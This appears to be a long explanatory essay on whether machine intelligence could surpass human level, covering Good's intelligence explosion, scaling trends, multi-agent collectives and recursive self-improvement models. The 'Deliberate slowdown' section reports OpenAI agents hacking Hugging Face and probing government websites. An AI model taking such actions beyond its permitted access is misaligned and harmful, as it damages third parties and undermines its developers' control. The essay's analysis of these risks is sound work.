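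AI forecasters have so far underestimated AI progress too, Astral Codex Ten notes. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. But specialists at the institute said that telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress only makes it raise all its AI estimates, without working out what would follow.

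More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91, which would be almost no help in deciding whose view of 2050 to trust.

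## Why would machine intelligence go beyond the human level?

There are two good reasons to doubt that machines would stop at the human level. The method that produced a human-level machine could probably produce a better one. Even if it couldn't, people could run thousands of fast copies of the machine, and together these copies might outperform an entire field of human experts.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

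In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

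I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good expected ultraintelligence before 2000, which was clearly too early. His guess that it would use vast artificial neural circuitry looks much better today.

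Good starts with a machine that already far surpasses people, so he doesn't explain how machines would get past the human level in the first place. Chalmers fills this gap by dividing the route to superintelligence into stages:

1. AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

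He argues that each stage will follow the previous one within decades, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

The step from the first stage to the second depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, then almost by definition people will soon be able to build AI that exceeds the human level. So his argument relies mainly on the premise that the method will be extendible.

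Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't easily be extended beyond it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but parents can't refine the process to get a genius. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. Machine learning looks much more promising, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

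Chess shows that a method can take machines past the human level. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and chess programs have kept improving since. But a chess program can learn from winning and losing, whereas language models start by learning from human writing. It is less obvious that a method that relies on human examples can surpass the best humans.

Chalmers uses Good's reasoning to get from the second stage to the third. He assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%.

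Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he thinks the gains might well grow instead. His example is Alan Turing, who could design a computer when an average person could design nothing of importance. This is weak evidence, because Turing also had an excellent education and talented colleagues.

### The advantages of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues give another reason to expect superintelligence, which is that software has several advantages over a brain:

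- It can take in and produce information much faster. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- It can think faster on better hardware, or follow more lines of thought at once.
- It can have a far larger working memory and can memorise large parts of the internet.
- It can move to another computer, perhaps even while it is running.
- Engineers can copy it exactly, along with everything it has learned, and can pause or restore the copies whenever they like.
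- Copies can share their experiences in detail, so a lesson that one of them learns can help to train the rest.

These advantages grow as computers improve. People benefit from faster computers too, but they still read and talk at the same speed.

Digital minds also have disadvantages. Analogue hardware, which works with continuous signals instead of digits, could in principle use less energy. Genewein and colleagues also describe an argument by N. Lawrence that people form deep, general ideas because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of raw data may not need such ideas and so may never develop them.

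### Many fast copies against a research field

Suppose an AI does research as well as an average scientist in its field but thinks ten times as fast. It can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a scientist works about 2,000. One copy therefore does as much work in a year as about 44 scientists.

To meet the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI, the copies would have to do ten years' work by 20,000 experts within a single year. That would take

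200,000 ÷ 43.8 ≈ 4,600 copies

None of these copies is smarter than an average scientist. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of fast human-level systems, and find it hard to argue that together they would not be an artificial superintelligence.

The same copies might not even reach Chalmers's second stage, because he assumes that extra speed alone adds no intelligence. Toby Ord (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he uses the term "labour explosion" for the rapid growth that results if AI systems become more efficient without becoming more intelligent.

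More copies can't fully make up for a lack of speed. At human thinking speed, about 46,000 copies would do the same number of hours of work. But suppose a problem would take one scientist ten years because each step depends on the one before. A copy at human speed would need more than two years, even working without breaks, and would miss the deadline. A copy that thinks ten times as fast would need only 12 weeks.

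Equal hours also may not produce equal results. Copies of one system are likely to share the same blind spots, whereas 20,000 scientists with different backgrounds may try a wider range of ideas. Organising the copies well is another problem. Some work can't be sped up. If a cell culture takes a month to grow, 4,600 copies still have to wait a month. The copies would therefore have a much bigger advantage in mathematics than in medicine, but ASI has to outperform people at virtually everything.

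The example also starts with a competent scientist, while AGI only has to match a typical person, who couldn't do research in physics. Thousands of copies of that person wouldn't help much. But if the system could learn physics as a student does, every copy made afterward would already know it. Today's models are poor at this kind of lasting learning.

### A scale that continues above the human level

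Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two of Genewein's co-authors, proposed a mathematical measure of intelligence in 2007. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

The sum covers every task μ that a computer could simulate. V(μ) is the agent's expected reward on that task, from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more. A 3-bit task has a weight of 1/8, and a 10-bit task about 1/1,000.

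The measure also rewards breadth. Suppose there were only three tasks, with lengths of 3, 4 and 5 bits. A specialist that got full reward on the first and none on the others would score 0.125. A generalist that got 0.7 on each would score about 0.153.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable hypothesis about how its surroundings work and what earns a reward, and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-term reward across all of them, so it explores when it expects the information to increase that reward. A specialist may still beat AIXI at a particular task, because the score is an average over all computable surroundings, with simpler ones given more weight.

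AIXI gives the scale a maximum, and the theory gives no reason to think that people are close to it. However, no computer can run AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some computable approximations improve with more computing power, but the simplest ones need impractical amounts because they search through vast numbers of programs. Even at 60 bits, which is less memory than the word "computer" usually takes up as text, there are about 10¹⁸ possible programs, and each extra bit doubles that number.

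They suggest that training a large model to predict text may be a rough, computationally feasible version of how AIXI learns to predict its surroundings, but they call the arguments for this incomplete. They also mention the objection that the intelligence score averages over computable worlds, most of which are nothing like the real one, so an agent could raise its score by getting better at tasks nobody will ever need to do.

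### Physical and mathematical limits

Even an ASI far above the human level would face limits. Genewein and colleagues list several kinds:

| Limit | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|
| Speed of light | Sending a signal to the far side of the Earth in under about 0.07 seconds |
| Physics of computation | Erasing a bit at room temperature with less than about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or storing unlimited information in a finite space with finite energy |
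| Real time | Observing a drug's ten-year effects in an afternoon, unless a simulation is accurate enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building a chip factory instantly |
| Incomplete information | Forecasting the exact weather months ahead from imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Playing provably perfect chess, which would require searching an enormous number of positions |
| Logic | Writing a program that can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop |

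We can infer little from these limits about what ASI could do in practice. For example, chess programs can't play perfectly, but they beat every human. For many problems, we can only learn how good a computationally feasible approximation can be by finding one and running it. We therefore can't tell from the table whether ASI could cure ageing.

The limits on machine intelligence also apply to people, and Chalmers sees little reason to think human thought is close to them. He says it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the maximum. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can be as large as its owners can afford.

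### Does intelligence depend on its surroundings?

François Chollet, who designed the ARC benchmarks, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that a brain on its own isn't very intelligent. It develops human intelligence only with a body, a language and a culture, and most human achievements depend on tools and knowledge that other people created. A cleverer brain in the same surroundings might not achieve much more, just as most people with very high IQs don't make great discoveries. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt to survive, which supports part of this view.

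Chollet's argument is a good reason to doubt that one brilliant machine working in isolation would transform science. But AI systems already learn from human books and use human software. They can also improve their surroundings, because a proof or program written by one copy can save all the others effort. Chollet could reply that culture still improves slowly, since much of it depends on experiments and on persuading people. That might slow machines' progress beyond the human level, but it doesn't explain why they would stop there.

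Chollet also thinks all intelligence is specialised for certain kinds of problem. This is compatible with ASI, which only has to outperform people at the things people do.

### Different meanings of "intelligence"

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained, in a piece for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers refused to define his stages when he presented them in a talk. Chalmers does define them in his paper, but his definitions compare AI with people, and people with mice, which assumes that such different minds belong on a single scale.

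Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids this assumption by using two specific abilities. The first, which might be programming, must amplify itself, so that systems with more of it can build systems with even more. The second is an ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, and it must improve when the first improves enough. But it isn't clear that the second would improve, since today's agents are much better at programming than at research that calls for judgement.

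In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that people use "intelligence" in one sense to predict superintelligence and in another to argue that it would be dangerous. In the first sense, it means the full range of human thought, including questioning one's own goals, while in the second it means skill at achieving whatever goals a system has. A system with the first kind of intelligence might reject a harmful goal, and the usual argument for superintelligence may not show that the second kind is coming.

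This is a bigger problem for the claim that ASI could cause a catastrophe than for the claim that it could exist. Thousands of copies of an AI that outperform a research field in every kind of work would be ASI whether or not they question their goals. A system that can question a goal also won't necessarily give it up, since many intelligent people have knowingly done terrible things.

### The abstraction barrier

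The most serious doubt about extending today's methods is that models learn mainly from human writing, which already divides the world into concepts such as "force" and "cause". A model might become very good at recombining these concepts but never form a fundamentally new one from raw data. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier.

They credit the idea to one of their co-authors, Alexander Lerchner. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), he argues that computation is not a physical process in its own right, because someone has to decide which physical states stand for which symbols. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. It computes "and" if high means "true", but "or" if high means "false". Lerchner thinks that only an agent with experiences can make this choice. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) adds that someone also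 has to decide what counts as an input and an output.

Lerchner's paper is about whether AI can be conscious, and showing that AI can't discover new concepts would take a further argument. Engineers decide what the voltages in a computer mean, but it isn't clear why that should limit what the computer can discover. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. Its designers did give it the rules, so it didn't have to work out from raw data what a piece or a win was.

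To illustrate the barrier, Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that it could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to Einstein's, and they relied on telescopes and experiments as well as books. Even 20,000 pre-Newtonian scholars would surely not have managed it in ten years, so a model could fail this test and still outperform a large group of experts.

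Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a fairer test, in which an AI has the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he said that AI clearly couldn't pass it.

AI's mathematical results from 2026 show that it can do more than repeat what people already know. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also mention a proposed, computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantages of quantum computers. Some other results on their list are still "candidate" solutions.

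However, people had posed these problems and invented the concepts used to state them. Genewein and colleagues think that AI's achievements so far mostly explore or combine existing ideas rather than create new ways of thinking. That may be right, but proving a theorem can require a new concept. Évariste Galois developed the idea of a group, now central to algebra, while working out which equations have solutions of a certain kind. To find out whether AI has done anything similar, mathematicians would have to look in its proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere, because a computer check shows only whether a proof is valid.

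If the barrier is real, developers might overcome it by training AI on sensor data and experiments. AI would then have to test new concepts against the physical world, so progress might slow to the pace of experimental science. Genewein and colleagues think that many copies could reach superintelligence together even if no single copy could overcome the barrier. That would be hard if the copies couldn't form new concepts at all, because researchers sometimes solve a problem by inventing a new concept, and adding copies would not supply that ability.

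## Could scale, new methods or many cooperating AIs be enough for superintelligence?

More computing power probably wouldn't turn a single human-level model into a superintelligence, but it could run enormous numbers of copies. Whether those copies could outperform a large organisation of experts depends on how well they divide the work, and experiments on this have had very mixed results.

Genewein and colleagues describe three routes from AGI to superintelligence that don't require AI to improve itself: scaling up current methods, finding new ones, and organising many AIs into a collective. Progress on one can help the others. For example, a method that makes models cheaper to run also makes larger collectives affordable.

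### How fast effective compute is growing

Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation as it did a year earlier. Investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. Multiplying these gives

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

which they round down to tenfold a year.

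The investment trend can't last for long. If spending grew 2.5-fold every year for a decade, it would be about 9,500 times higher. An industry that starts at $100 billion a year would end up spending about $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times what the world economy now produces in a year.

If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still multiply by 4.5 each year, with hardware contributing a factor of 1.5 and algorithms a factor of 3. Genewein and colleagues use a cautious factor of four to estimate how quickly the cost of running a fixed AI workload would fall. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten.

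| What keeps growing | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware, investment and algorithms | 10 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4 times | About 1,000 times | About 1 million times |
| Hardware only | 1.5 times | About 8 times | About 58 times |

Small errors in the yearly growth rate compound into large ones. One recent estimate puts algorithmic progress at six times a year instead of three. At that rate, effective compute would grow 22.5-fold a year, and after five years it would be nearly 60 times the amount shown in the first row of the table.

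The figure for algorithms is also limited because it measures how much less computation it now takes to match an old result, such as the score of a famous image classifier from 2012. An algorithm that needs less computation to match old results may not help as much with things no system can do yet.

### Why more compute need not bring proportional gains

As developers use more computation to train a model, its prediction errors shrink in a regular way. The formulas that describe this are called scaling laws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

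L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data, and C is the amount of compute. L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

In many experiments with language models, α is small. If it is 0.05, ten times as much compute removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. Halving that part of the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. An increase that large would take six years if effective compute grew tenfold a year, and ten years if it grew fourfold.

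A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, and once investment stops growing, any that remain must come from greater efficiency. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that scaling can continue despite diminishing returns only if hardware and algorithms keep doubling in efficiency, and that nobody yet knows how regularly they will.

Scaling laws have held while models grew about a millionfold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But they are patterns in past results, so they could fail at larger scales. They also predict technical measures, not usefulness. GPT-4.5 improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted, yet OpenAI discontinued it.

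A steady fall in loss can have uneven effects on what a model can do. If a task has 20 steps that all have to go right, raising a model's reliability on each step from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5% raises its chance of finishing the task from 12% to 36% and then to 60%. A test that gives credit only for finished tasks would make this look like a sudden new ability. Some researchers think many of the surprising jumps in AI's abilities come from tests of this kind. A fall in loss can also bring little visible improvement if the model already finishes nearly every task.

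Genewein and colleagues therefore leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute would produce exponential growth in capability, steady growth, or something in between.

Another argument is that intelligence is a kind of search. Planning means searching through possible futures, and learning means searching through possible explanations, so more compute should mean more intelligence. But blind search quickly requires too much compute, as in the simplest approximations of AIXI. Strong chess programs play well because they are good at choosing which positions to examine. Language models can also use extra compute when answering a question, by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches, but in present models the benefit levels off fairly soon.

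Scale is much more certain to provide large numbers of AIs. If effective compute grew 10-billion-fold, someone who can run one copy of a model today could run 10 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. This holds only if the model stays the same size. If better models need far more compute, there would be far fewer copies of the best one.

### Shortages of data, chips and energy

A shortage of data mainly threatens scaling, because larger models need more training data. The Chinchilla model outperformed larger models that had trained on too little data for their size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade.

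Models can produce unlimited text, but training each new model on the last one's raw output can make performance level off or even get worse. A more promising method is to use extra compute to get better answers than the model would normally give, then train the next model on those answers. AlphaZero learned board games this way. It used search to find better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, then trained the network to choose such moves directly.

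Like other training by trial and error, this works best when a computer can check the results. A shortage of human data therefore seems unlikely to stop progress in mathematics or programming, but it could seriously slow progress on tasks that need judgement.

The cost of chips and energy may be a harder limit. Data centres need electricity, land and water as well as chips. Each added chip also contributes less if the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Genewein and colleagues think these costs could become a major obstacle if progress depends on scale alone.

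Revenue from AI could pay for its growth. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, $100 billion a year would become nearly $10 trillion after five years. Investors would pay that only if they expected AI to earn enormous sums, which it might do if it could replace a large share of skilled work. More efficient designs also help, such as "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parts for each piece of text.

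The table above suggests that effective compute could still grow a millionfold in ten years even if investors stopped increasing their spending. Without rising investment, scaling would be a much slower route to superintelligence, but still a possible one.

### Additions to the present approach, and replacements for it

New methods could either add to today's approach or replace it, and many researchers are working on additions. One is continual learning, which is difficult because training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before. Another is longer memory. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, compares each piece of text with every other piece, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid these comparisons, so their computation only doubles when the text does. A model can also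 look things up in a store of documents instead of holding everything in memory. A third addition is a better world model, which LeCun also thinks machines need.

These additions may contribute less to the step from AGI to ASI than they seem to. Genewein and colleagues expect that some of them will be necessary just to reach AGI, so developers would already have used them by then. Small improvements also account for most past progress in algorithms. A forecast that assumes algorithms will keep getting three times more efficient every year already includes many improvements of this sort, so treating them as a separate reason to expect ASI would count them twice.

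A replacement for today's AI technology could be a completely new type of network, a new way of training, or hardware that works more like a brain. It might need far less data or energy, or overcome a limit that additions to existing technology could not.

It is very hard to predict when a replacement will arrive. Forecasters can extend the trend in effective compute because they have years of measurements, but they have no such record for breakthroughs. The transformer dates from 2017, and one invention of that importance is little basis for estimating when the next will come. Describing the next one in detail would also require much of the work of inventing it.

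Genewein and colleagues think replacements for the present approach are most likely to come if it reaches its limits, since researchers would then have a strong reason to look for alternatives. That incentive makes a permanent halt less likely, but it doesn't guarantee success. Physicists, for example, have spent about a century trying to reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics.

### Do neural networks have a ceiling?

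The current approach could reach its limits because of flaws in how neural networks learn. One flaw can arise when a model learns to act from records of other people's actions. For example, a model might train on doctors' notes that record prescriptions but leave out the scans behind them. In the notes, a prescription is good evidence that a scan found something. If the model writes a prescription itself, it may treat that prescription as evidence that the patient is ill, even though nobody has done a scan. More notes of the same kind wouldn't fix this, because they would leave out the scans too.

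Genewein and colleagues list other possible flaws, including models' tendency to state falsehoods confidently and to obey instructions hidden in a web page. They suspect the second problem may be unavoidable in a system trained to predict varied text as well as possible.

The main reply is that all these problems have become less severe with newer models. Developers have also kept adding to the basic approach, and reinforcement learning now uses about as much compute as the original text training, or more. A model that learns from its own actions can discover that a prescription doesn't make a patient ill.

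A ceiling on neural networks' abilities would matter most if it kept them from reaching AGI. If a neural network became an AGI, the ceiling could prevent ASI only if it lay between the abilities of one typical person and those of a large organisation of experts. That is possible, but the ceiling would have to limit what copies of the AGI could do together, not just what each could do alone. Copies that can't learn well from experience might still outperform an organisation by checking one another's work, unless they all made the same mistakes.

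### How a collective could outperform its members

An aircraft manufacturer can build an airliner, which no single person knows how to do, because it divides the work among thousands of people. AIs could divide work in the same way. In a project to design a battery, one agent could read the chemistry literature, another could run simulations, and others could estimate costs and look for errors. No agent would need to keep the whole project in its working memory.

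An AI collective could take the form of a company, with one system directing the rest, or a market in which agents buy and sell one another's work. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI chief executive could communicate directly with every employee. Human companies need layers of managers partly because one person can't listen to 10,000 people.

Specialisation would make a collective of AIs stronger, but today's collectives have little of it. Their "specialists" are often the same model with different instructions, so most of the benefit comes from working on several tasks at once.

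Larger groups are also harder to coordinate. A group of n agents has n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might need to talk. Ten agents form 45 pairs, but 1,000 agents form almost 500,000. A hierarchy needs far fewer connections, though information may get lost each time a manager summarises it. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that performance first rose and then fell as agents joined a team, while the amount of text they processed grew with the square of their number. In algebra and logic, accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one.

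### Why identical copies add less

A standard statistical formula shows how much the copies' shared blind spots matter when they all answer the same question and someone averages their answers:

effective number of agents = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the actual number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.2, 16 agents are equivalent to only four independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under five.

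Real teams may not follow this formula exactly. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small trial to estimate whether a team has a hard limit like this or whether extra agents still add independent evidence. Mixing different agents can help a lot. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), two agents with different models and personas did better than 16 identical ones.

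This is a serious problem for a plan to get better answers by asking a million copies the same question. It is less of a problem if each copy works on a different part of a project.

### What the team experiments measured

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a leader, some worked as equals, and some combined the two. In others, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers together. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

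The table shows a single agent's success rate and the percentage by which teams raised or lowered it. In financial analysis, for example, the best teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, an increase of 81%.

| Work | Single agent's success rate | Best reported team result | Worst reported team result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
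| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. Even the small gains in the table may overstate the benefit, since they come from picking the best type of team after seeing the results. The software and command-line tests also used only 20 tasks each, so differences of 2% there mean very little.

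How easily the work can be divided seems to explain the two extreme results. An analyst can study a company's regulatory filings, news coverage and operations separately and then combine the findings. But making a wall in Minecraft means looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall, in that order. A team assigned the recipe lookup and inventory check to separate agents, though a single agent could do both with almost no effort, and the team used up its budget on messages.

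Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, teams may therefore become less useful for those tasks. They could still help with the harder tasks that people will give better models, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time.

These results are weaker evidence against the collective route than they appear. The largest teams had only four agents. More importantly, the experiment divided a fixed budget among the agents, whereas the collective route assumes that the budget grows with the number of agents. Human organisations waste a lot of effort on meetings but still achieve things no individual could. An AI collective could be equally wasteful and still count as ASI if it outperformed a large group of experts.

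There is little evidence yet about what happens when both the team of AIs and the budget are large. Cursor, which sells AI coding tools, had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls it a successful proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software". The result is impressive for such a large project, but a good team of human programmers would do better. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, so independent tests would be more convincing. A useful test would give thousands of agents a research problem that experts haven't solved and see whether results keep improving as researchers add agents and compute.

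### Deliberate slowdown

People could also choose to slow AI down. This could hold back all three routes, but large training runs would be the easiest to stop because they need huge data centres that are hard to hide. A few researchers looking for a new method would be much harder to stop.

Companies sometimes slow down AI development, as OpenAI did in 2026. In August, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its agents had earlier hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and there was early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources into safety work.

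The new security measures caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). After the hack, OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Such restrictions would hold back groups of cooperating agents as well as the training of new models.

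OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites, as KQED reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. By late October, it had resumed some of this work or was preparing to, judging by the section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences in OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Pauses this short make little difference to long-term forecasts. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, delaying all progress by two weeks would leave it only about 8% lower. The August pause delayed only part of that progress, since OpenAI continued smaller training runs and chip makers kept improving their products.

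A longer slowdown would have to overcome competition. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's push to go faster. Countries face similar pressure, because one that holds back may fall behind economically or militarily. Genewein and colleagues consider effective international coordination difficult and perhaps unrealistic, but they think a major accident could make further scaling politically impossible. OpenAI's pauses partly support the point about accidents, since both followed incidents involving its own agents, but the pauses were voluntary and nothing obliged competitors to join them.

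## Could AI that does AI research set off an intelligence explosion?

People could still do the research themselves on the three routes described so far. On a fourth route, recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that produces the next AI. If this made AI capability rise far faster than before, it would be the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Simple models show how that could happen, but the outcome depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much computing power it needs. Present estimates are too uncertain to settle either question.

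### Genetic, memetic and cooperative improvement

Genewein and colleagues compare recursive self-improvement with the ways humans became more capable. In the form that resembles genetic change, AI writes better code or designs for its successors, including better chips. An AI's code can change in an afternoon, much faster than human genes can. An early example of this form is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that it found algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

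The memetic form resembles human culture, in that AI produces proofs, software tools and notes that later systems can reuse or learn from. AlphaZero improved this way by training on its own games while its design stayed the same.

In the cooperative form, AI agents specialise, which makes their work cheaper, and the savings pay for more agents and further specialisation. Each gain in efficiency therefore helps to fund the next, which doesn't happen when agents are simply added to a team. Genewein and colleagues think it is unclear how much this form will matter, since today's agents specialise very little.

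Most mathematical models track how efficiently software uses computers, so they describe the genetic form best.

### The standard model

Ord starts with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI can mean how efficiently software uses computing power. The left-hand side is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive researchers are.

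The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 68%, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth that a given team can achieve falls by 29% each time A doubles. With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows in percentage terms.

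Now suppose AI can do all the research as well as people can. The amount of labour then depends on how many AI researchers the available computers can run:

L = C × A

where C is the computing power devoted to research. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Even if C stays fixed, progress can now speed up further progress. A grows faster than exponentially if the growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, is above one, exponentially if it is exactly one, and more slowly if it is below one. The exponent is above one when λ is larger than β, which means that the extra AI researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

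Ord notes that Tom Davidson and colleagues take this step in a 2026 working paper, and that Ray Solomonoff did something similar in 1985. Taking this step means assuming that AI can do every part of the research. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however fast AI did the rest.

Many estimates use the returns ratio, λ/β, instead of the growth exponent. This ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call it r, while Ord uses r for the growth exponent. Both quantities equal one when λ equals β, so acceleration begins at r = 1 under either definition. Above or below that point, the two values can differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, for example, r is 1.5 for Eth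 and Davidson but 1.25 for Ord.

### Two worked cases

Suppose A starts at 1 and the constant δ × C^λ equals 1 a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the solution is

A(t) = 1 ÷ (1 − t/4)⁴

where t is in years. The first doubling takes 0.64 years and each later one takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. The doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into four years.

Swapping the two values, so that λ is 0.5 and β is 0.75, gives

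A(t) = (1 + t/4)⁴

The first doubling now takes 0.76 years, and each later one takes 1.19 times as long as the one before.

| Time | A if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75 | A if λ = β | A if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 5.1 | 7.4 | 16 |
| 3 years | 9.4 | 20 | 256 |
| 3.6 years | 13 | 37 | 10,000 |
| 4 years | 16 | 55 | Infinite |

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model must stop working before the four years are up. But it could be accurate long enough to predict a very large change, since A is already 10,000 times its starting value after 3.6 years.

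Even in the slow case, where progress slows from the start, AI software becomes 16 times as efficient in four years without any new chips.

### Generation time

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a definite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the model's particular equation. If A instead grows at a rate of A × log A, starting from 2, it reaches about 168 after two years and 1.1 million after three, but never becomes infinite. AI research might follow this pattern if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew.

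A bigger problem for the infinite version is that AI improves in steps. A new system can't help with research until people or other AI systems have designed, trained and tested it. Ord calls the length of one cycle the generation time. If every cycle takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 in a year, and 12 finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

Growth diverges only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite period. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, would all fit into two years. Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length increases without limit, so growth on this schedule never diverges.

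Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can already rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these rewrites soon stop producing improvements if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades.

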